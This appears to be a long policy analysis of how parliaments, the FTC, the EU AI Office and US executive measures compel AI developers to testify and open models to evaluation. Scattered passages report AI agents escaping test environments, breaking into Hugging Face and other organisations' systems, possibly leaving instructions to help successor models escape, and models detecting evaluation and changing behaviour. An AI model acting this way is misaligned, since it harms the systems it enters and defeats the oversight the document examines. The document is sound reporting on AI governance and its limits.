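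According to LBC, Booth-Smith also told the committee that Anthropic's Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month and that the most immediate risks were in cyber security.

If a company had refused, the committee could have ordered a witness to attend. Most Commons select committees have the power "to send for persons, papers and records", and the serjeant at arms can deliver a formal summons. A committee cannot itself punish anyone who ignores the summons. It has to report the refusal to the whole House, which can declare the person in contempt. The House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned a non-member since the nineteenth century, so in practice it can do little more than express disapproval.

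Witnesses in two earlier cases responded differently to that threat. In 2011 Rupert Murdoch and his son James, whose company owned a newspaper that had hacked phones, told a committee they could not attend on the date it had asked for, but came after it summoned them. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the campaign to leave the European Union, refused a summons in 2018. The House admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser. The Murdochs had a business reputation to protect with the public and regulators, while Cummings evidently lost nothing he cared about by refusing. In 2022 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a criminal offence to refuse a summons, which suggests it thought the existing penalties were too weak.

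Even formally, a Commons committee cannot compel people abroad or members of the House of Lords to attend. Booth-Smith is a peer, as was Allan, whom Facebook sent in Zuckerberg's place in 2018, so the committee could not have forced either to come. AI developers would probably obey a summons, as the Murdochs did, rather than refuse, as Cummings did, because they have products to sell in Britain and want a say in its laws.

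On 14 October the committee opened a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance, which will stay open as individual pieces of work finish (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee plans to track what companies and ministers have promised, return to unanswered questions and check what they say against independent evidence. It will also examine the reporting rules proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A standing inquiry gives the committee regular business, as petitions did for the medieval Parliament. Companies remain free to stop attending, but they could no longer expect the committee's scrutiny to end after one hearing.

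### The United States: the subpoena and three kinds of contempt

A committee of the US Congress can subpoena testimony or documents. If the witness refuses, the committee can ask its chamber, the House of Representatives or the Senate, to respond in three ways.

| Method | Who carries it out | What the witness faces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The Justice Department prosecutes after the chamber refers the case | One to twelve months in jail and a fine | The department may decline to prosecute |
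| Civil enforcement | A federal court, after the chamber or its committee sues | An order to comply, with court penalties for disobeying it | Litigation can take months or years |
| Inherent contempt | The chamber's own sergeant at arms | Arrest and detention | Neither chamber has detained anyone this way since the 1930s |

Criminal contempt of Congress can lead to prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, refused subpoenas from the House committee that investigated the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and each served four months in prison in 2024. The House also voted to hold two other former Trump aides, Mark Meadows and Dan Scavino, in contempt, but the Justice Department did not prosecute them. The threat of prison therefore depends on the executive branch as well as on Congress.

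A subpoena can make a technology executive attend a hearing, but it can't always make him answer questions. Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex trafficking, withheld documents subpoenaed by a US Senate subcommittee that was investigating the company. The Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to bring a civil case against him, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. Ferrer attended a hearing under subpoena in January 2017 but refused to answer questions, invoking his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

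All of these powers belong to the majority party. Committees issue subpoenas by majority vote or through a chair to whom the majority has delegated the power, and contempt needs a majority of the full chamber. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI datasets. House Democrats were in the minority and could not call hearings themselves, so in August Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for public hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would testify under oath.

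Johnson had little reason to agree. He had met Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Casar and his colleagues also wrote directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking among other things whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints. The companies faced no legal risk if they missed the 24 August deadline.

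### Nvidia's chief executive before Congress

The Republican majority did threaten to subpoena Jensen Huang of Nvidia that autumn. Nvidia designs the chips that most frontier models run on but is not one of the main frontier developers. Lawmakers wanted to know how its restricted chips were reaching China. They also asked about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling chips. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency.

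Three House committee chairs had asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November. He resigned as chief executive on 11 November. In a letter the next day, they gave him until the following evening to confirm that he would give a closed-door interview on 1 December, "or a subpoena will be issued" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). One of the chairs, Brian Mast, told reporters that day that Huang had agreed to testify, so the threat may have settled the terms of an appearance he had already accepted. He probably still knew what would happen if he refused, because the chairs were in the majority and could carry out their threat.

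Huang was chief executive again by the time of the interview, after President Trump intervened with Nvidia's board. Mast said the phrases he heard most often from Huang were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave evidence to the same committees a day later. According to Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat quoted in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations in China. Jensen Huang had not mentioned this. The committees could check an evasive witness's account because they questioned two people separately about the same events, which they could not do in a hearing with one policy representative from each company.

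On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee, at a hearing the House's subpoena threat had not covered. He conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed companies far down the supply chain. He said he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, but acknowledged that it may have been smuggling them in 2025, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. Senator Elizabeth Warren reminded him that he had once claimed to know where every Nvidia chip was. He now told the committee that tracing them was difficult if not impossible and that "no company alone can stop smuggling", according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*.

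Exactly a year earlier, on 3 December 2025, Huang had met privately with Republicans from the same committee. Several of them called the meeting positive and productive, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate over Intensifying AI Race* (2025). The committee had the same legal powers on both dates, but it became more willing to confront him after reports of smuggling and espionage. The scandal also wiped more than $1 trillion off Nvidia's market value.

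The hearing was about export controls, as its title in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows. Both parties could agree that American chips should not reach the Chinese military, but they have not agreed in the same way on whether developers should have to submit their models for testing. Huang's case is therefore good evidence that Congress can get a very powerful executive to testify when both parties want him there, but weaker evidence that it will do so over model safety.

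Republican and Democratic senators also voted to subpoena the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he did not appear at a public hearing scheduled for 17 December.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control on 3 January 2027. Casar will then no longer need Johnson's permission for a hearing. On election day he again called for AI chief executives to testify under oath. According to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*, Senator Ed Markey told technology executives that Democrats would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas we'll be printing". Huang can also expect more questions, since Chuck Schumer, the incoming Senate majority leader, said the December hearing was "just the start".

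The new majority will still face limits. The House's subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends, so the new committees will have to issue their own. A criminal contempt referral will go to a Justice Department under President Trump, who remains in office until January 2029 and has been close to several of the executives concerned. If the department declines to prosecute, Democrats will have to sue or revive inherent contempt. Trump can also veto any bill they pass after the hearings, and Democrats are divided over AI.

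These limits matter less in practice because few large companies want to defy Congress openly. A listed company would have to explain a contempt vote to its investors, while its competitors would probably testify. In 2020 the chief executives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google testified about their market power. I am cautious about reading much into that, though, because testifying about market power does not commit a company to opening its systems.

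### The Federal Trade Commission

Federal agencies can compel companies to provide information without a vote in Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or testimony. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can also order companies to file special reports for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. If a company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the order.

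The FTC has issued orders of the second kind to AI developers. In January 2024 it sent them to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships. In September 2025 it sent them to seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and xAI, about companion chatbots and their effects on children.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the AI industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. That does not establish that any company has received a compulsory order. The FTC generally keeps its demands confidential, and one may become public only when a company formally challenges it. An agency can demand internal documents that no witness would read out at a hearing, but the public may not learn for years what it obtained.

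### Whether hearings obtain more than attendance

An Australian Senate committee spent eight months on AI in 2024, but the companies that appeared before it told it very little. Its final report complained of "the disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Executives from Amazon, Google and Meta declined to say directly how they used people's data to train their models. ScreenHub's *'Unprecedented theft'* reports that the chair, Tony Sheldon, compared their evidence to "a cheap magic trick".

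The 2026 hearings produced more. Kwon's apology matters least, because apologising is easy once the prime minister has made the breach public. His account of who at OpenAI had known about the breach is more valuable, since outsiders could hardly have found that out for themselves. OpenAI also publicly committed to a review of past tests and to faster notification. Lawmakers can now hold it to both promises, although neither is legally binding.

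There is also some evidence that companies changed their positions, but it is mixed. In June Altman urged Congress to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. By October his company was asking for compulsory incident reporting in both Sydney and London. This was a limited move towards binding rules, because a company that must report incidents can still decide for itself when to release a model. The summer's incidents, rather than the hearings, may have caused the change. Google DeepMind and Meta made no similar concession in London.

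What witnesses risked by answering honestly explains these differences better than how they came to appear. Kwon, who came voluntarily and was fairly open, was discussing a breach that was already widely known. Huang, who came under threat of subpoena and mostly said that he could not remember, faced possible legal trouble over exports. The companies in 2024 faced claims from copyright holders over their training data. A subpoena makes it riskier to stay away but does not reduce the risk of answering honestly.

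Australia's joint committee made 46 recommendations in its final report, published at the end of November. It wants companies to be required to report possible unauthorised activity by their AI, but it would bar regulators from using those reports to impose penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. Companies would therefore risk less by being candid, but they would not have complete immunity.

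The committee also recommended a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Companies that train their models abroad might meet the requirement through the network of national AI safety institutes. None of this is law yet. The committee wants evaluators inside the companies, as well as executives testifying before Parliament, because none of the 2026 hearings gave lawmakers access to a model or to a company's training records.

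## The EU AI Act: duties tied to the European market

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, confirms on a question-and-answer page that the duties apply wherever the company is established. Offering a model to European customers over the internet counts as placing it on the market, even if all the servers are outside the EU.

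*Article 54*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a company outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative keeps the model's technical documents ready for the Commission and deals with the Commission's requests. A representative who has reason to think the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission why. The Commission therefore has an address in Europe for every developer that complies, whereas Canadian officials could serve their summons on Mark Zuckerberg only if he entered Canada.

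All providers must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models too. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove the duties on systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

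These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of the supervision. Its mildest formal power, under *Article 91*, is to request information. The Commission may ask a provider for the documents the law requires it to keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested".

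Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may request access to the model through an API (the connection that customers' software uses) or by other technical means, including the source code.

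The Commission spelled out those means in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission may also make the company switch off logging of what the evaluators do, so that the company cannot study the tests and prepare for them. The Commission sets the timing and scope. The EU can already demand the "employee-like access" that Australia's joint committee has only recommended.

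Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers its own remedies during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

All this may take months, during which the model could stay on sale. The July regulation therefore lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, but there must also be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

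These articles do not let officials search a company's offices, so the Commission depends on the company to hand over the documents and give it access to the model.

### What a refusal costs

*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that, intentionally or negligently, does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
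- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested
- withholds access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate

The Commission could fine a company for refusing to let anyone check its model, even if the model is safe. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

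The maximum fine is the same for an incomplete answer as for a complete refusal of access, but the Commission must set each fine according to the nature, gravity and duration of the offence. Stigler's warning about uniform penalties would apply if it always charged the maximum. The Commission must also give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

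For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion, which equals about 11 days' sales. The loss from leaving Europe depends on how much the company sells there. The table is based on the assumption that each euro of lost sales reduces profit by 50 cents, because the company would also spend less on computing and other expenses.

| European share of turnover | Sales lost in a year | Profit lost in a year | Maximum fine |
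|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €2 billion | €1 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 10% | €4 billion | €2 billion | €1.2 billion |
| 20% | €8 billion | €4 billion | €1.2 billion |

The shares and the profit margin are illustrative. On these assumptions, a company that earns more than 6 per cent of its turnover in Europe would lose more from a year outside the market than from the maximum fine. If Europe accounts for 20 per cent of its turnover, a 30 per cent chance of losing the market for a year has the same expected cost as being certain to pay the maximum fine.

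The power to withdraw a model is therefore a stronger threat than the fine, at least in theory. But Article 93 applies to a particular model, and a company that had to withdraw its newest one could still sell older ones, so the table shows the most it would lose. The power resembles the American threat to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges, except that the EU's order would also deprive European customers of a product.

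### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how many tests to run or what to write down. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in such details, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. For example, the safety chapter gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Signing is voluntary, and signatories must still obey the Act.

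OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, the leading French developer, signed all the chapters of the Code that summer. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek was on the first list of signatories.

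Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the Code. It has to show by other means that it fulfils them, which could take more work because the AI Office does not know its methods in advance. In its guidelines, the Commission warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which probably favours signatories that have kept them.

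These advantages are modest, but they may have been enough to persuade providers to sign. Most of the relevant providers have done so, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission also calls informal technical talks the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and says the Office may use its formal powers where talks are not sufficient. A company that signs can therefore hope to deal with officials through talks rather than formal demands, although a company that was already cooperative could have hoped for this without signing.

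American developers have also made voluntary safety commitments to their own government. Unlike a company that drops those commitments, one that leaves the EU's Code still faces the Act's duties and fines.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but not those already in very close contact with the Commission.

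According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. At this stage, developers only had to describe these practices.

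The other set concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen later put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and twenty for copyright, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among them. Euractiv reported more than 30 for copyright alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit better with the total of just over 30 requests that the news agency AFP reported in October.

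It isn't clear that a company would have risked a fine by ignoring the first letter. Mätzler notes that its title was "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls the requests legally binding, but explains that nobody has to answer a simple request under the separate rules for AI systems. Article 91, which covers models, contains no such exemption. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request to a company that did not answer, and that the company would risk a fine after that. Companies therefore probably had to answer the first letter, but would not have risked a fine until the Commission had sent a second.

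More than 30 companies seem to have answered anyway. According to Arab48, the Commission was reviewing their replies by 11 October. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the rules had already made providers hand over information, but he would not say what. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies disclosed anything they would have preferred to withhold.

The AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests about the summer's incidents, namely the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations,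 and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

Both companies replied; KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* gives the date as 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced a fine or an order against any developer under these powers.

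The Commission put these questions to both companies even though they had signed the Code. In four months it obtained answers from some very powerful companies, which is more than the Australian Senate managed in 2024. The Commission had not publicly used its power to demand access. Using that power would show whether the Act can make companies provide more than answers.

### Models that are still in testing

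The first dispute over these powers may be about whether they apply to the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected.

The Commission rejects this. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example. The Commission also argues that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as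 a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The argument from Article 55 is the stronger one for a company that already sells a systemic-risk model in Europe, because it rests on the text of the Act. It is less convincing for a model that has never been offered to anyone. A developer could use such a model internally for months, and duties tied to the market do little about dangers that arise before a model goes on sale. Courts have not yet ruled on either argument.

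### Withholding a product

A company that dislikes the rules can leave Europe altogether, but no large company has done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might have to stop operating there if it could not comply with the draft Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The threat was not credible because losing the whole European market would have been too expensive.

Holding back a single product is much cheaper, and several companies have done it.

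| Product | First available elsewhere | Available in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | September 2024 | licence excluded companies based in the EU |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | spring 2025 |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 |

These delays show that a company unsure about the law will keep a product from hundreds of millions of Europeans for a few months, and that most such delays end, presumably because the company wants the sales. They are not evidence about the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, because all four products came out before those duties began. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Google's delay followed questions from the Irish data-protection regulator.

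Suppose the company with a €40 billion turnover makes a tenth of its sales in Europe and expects a new model to bring in half of those. A three-month delay would cost it at most €500 million in sales, or €250 million in profit on the earlier assumption, which is about a fifth of the maximum fine. If complying would cost more than €250 million, for instance because the Commission's tests would delay a launch elsewhere, the company would do better to keep the model out of Europe for a while. This would be lawful, so the Commission could not punish the company for refusing to comply.

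Quick and predictable tests would do more to prevent such delays than a heavier fine. Virkkunen has taken a step toward such tests, since the AI Office included guidance on conducting external evaluations with its requests to companies.

A developer's home government can prevent it from giving the EU access to a model. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes how it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model following US export-control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again. If the US forbids an export that the EU demands to see, the developer has to disobey one of them, and it will probably obey the government with jurisdiction over its headquarters. The Act contains penalties for a company that withholds access but none for a government that forces it to withhold access.

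### Pressure from Washington

The US government can also make enforcement expensive for the EU. President Trump accuses the EU of using technology laws to target American companies, and in August 2025 he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are American, Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to the tension. Tariffs could make European exporters with no connection to AI pay for a decision about an AI model, much as Florida's citrus growers nearly paid for American steel tariffs.

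There is decent evidence that the Commission will fine American companies anyway. In September 2025, within days of the threat, it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. In July 2026 it imposed another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and that September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. Both fines are of the same order of magnitude as the €1.2 billion in the example above.

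The fines are weaker evidence that the Commission would order a model off the market. Europeans could keep using Google while it paid, but withdrawing a leading AI model would disrupt European businesses that rely on it. Virkkunen says the most important task is to develop European models faster, so that the EU does not depend on American and Chinese ones. Until European models can replace the American ones, companies have some reason to doubt that the Commission would use its strongest power except in an emergency.

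### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office has about 125 staff. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is fewer than four people for each of the ten or so companies that received safety requests, and each company may release several models a year. Benifei says this is nowhere near enough staff for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also thinks the office needs far more people and technical expertise.

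A small team can send 30 letters and see who has not replied. It takes many more specialists to check whether the answers are true, or to test a model that its own developer has trouble controlling.

The Commission can draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and is building secure facilities in which to test models itself. It can also hire outside evaluators, but the July regulation requires it to consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. That could leave far fewer evaluators to choose from, because the firms with the most experience of testing frontier models usually got it by working for the developers. Irregular, for example, was Anthropic's partner in the tests in which Claude got onto the real internet.

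## Voluntary testing, the White House Accord and compulsory audits

Most governments that test frontier models can do so only with the developer's consent. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-known example. It cannot block a release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in October 2026 that it does not certify, approve or reject models, Infobae reports.

### What the testing institutes can see and do

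The Institute's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The announced terms covered testing and joint research on risks but did not include a power to delay a release.

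This kind of access has led to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the American centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards after government testers found a general method of getting round them. Both companies gave access and acted on the findings although nobody could have penalised them for refusing. But these are the companies' own accounts, and the repairs made their products more secure at little cost. The two cases don't show what a company would do if testers advised it to give up a profitable release.

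*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which an overseer must be able to observe what a party does, require it to justify itself and impose consequences. In Britain, the Institute can observe some of what developers do and a parliamentary committee can ask them for justifications, but neither can impose consequences on a developer that releases a dangerous model.

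Rost also points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour. Even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. An institute that sees a model only briefly before release may therefore get a misleading picture of it, however cooperative the developer is.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cyber security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber attack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

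Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The government would therefore see the model well before the public. The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

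An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) also mentions reports that the White House edited the order to meet industry objections. If those reports are right, the government made participation less demanding before asking anyone to participate, much as Barrett warned that parties weaken an agreement before they join it.

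Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order matters more than its voluntary form suggests, because it sets up classified benchmarks and a review period that the government runs. The point is fair because a later president or Congress could make the existing review compulsory, though a later president could also abolish it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

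The review is also narrow. The order provides for tests of cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The public could not easily learn how the framework worked. On 9 September, more than a month after the 60 days had run out, a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking Trump to publish it, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It is sensible to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them, but secrecy about the terms is harder to defend. A voluntary scheme relies heavily on reputation, and staying out does not hurt a company's reputation if nobody outside the government knows about it.

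### Twenty jurisdictions and their institutes

Britain's arrangement is typical. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined nineteen countries and the European Union. None of them hosts a frontier developer by the study's definition, so the sample excludes the United States and China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, official guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI. They accepted only the original texts, not summaries or news reports. They sorted individual provisions into four areas:

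- assessment of risks to whole sectors or societies
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, and the monitoring needed to detect breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

When they completed a search in an area and found nothing, they recorded this as a result. They also asked outside experts on each jurisdiction to check for omissions.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on evaluation, 136 in all. Only six were in binding law. Ninety allowed or required self-assessment, and thirty allowed for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offered a choice and count in both groups.

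The researchers found an evaluation body of some kind in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings. The named safety or evaluation institutes in Britain, Canada, Germany, India, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Switzerland and France had no enforcement powers.

This is good evidence about the institutes, because a legal power to fine a company or stop a release would normally appear in a published text. The exact count of binding duties is less certain. According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its results list an article of South Korea's AI law as one that applies to developers. The study is also a working paper, used AI tools for much of the extraction, and left out national security, where governments may have unpublished powers.

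An institute without powers can still be useful. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the British institute published an account of nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, when AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Companies, lawmakers and other regulators could act on information like this. But the institute could publish it only because companies give it models to test. An institute that embarrassed developers too often might receive fewer models, or receive them later.

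### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

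The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Management monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The monitoring covers cyber security, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility of a model breaking into other systems. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

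Banks and listed companies already have similar layers. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, this is the Accord's main strength, because six of the largest technology companies have accepted that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. A serious problem would reach directors who are supposed to supervise management, not just engineers whose bosses want to launch a product.

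According to the same analysis, the Accord imposes no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also does not say who may act as an auditor, how the auditor should test, or what a board committee must do if the auditor finds a serious danger. The company may choose and pay its own auditor, and it does not have to publish the results. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

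The promise to meet regularly carries a legal risk, because competitors that agree on how to run their businesses may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. A company could therefore have a defensible reason to miss the meetings, or to attend but refuse to discuss delaying a dangerous model. The president's signature on the Accord cannot remove that risk, but a statute could do so by permitting specified discussions about safety.

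### The deadlines of December and January

The Accord originally had no timetable. In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four senior officials, and it adopted its charter in the middle of the month, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first dates, according to a White House statement cited by CNA (2026).

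| Layer | What the company should do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | announce a process for monitoring its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

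The dates make the Accord easier to check, because a company either has an auditor on 1 January or does not. But they cover only the first steps. A company can hire an auditor in December and give it no access until the summer, and none of the dates is a deadline for finishing an audit. The wording about the board is weaker still, because a company commits only to aim to hold the meeting and could keep that commitment without holding it.

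Some of this requires little new work from the companies. Many AI developers had internal safety teams before the Accord, as Crowell & Moring point out, so they may only need to give an existing team a formal role. The external audit would be the first real burden, and its size depends on terms that each company will negotiate with its auditor.

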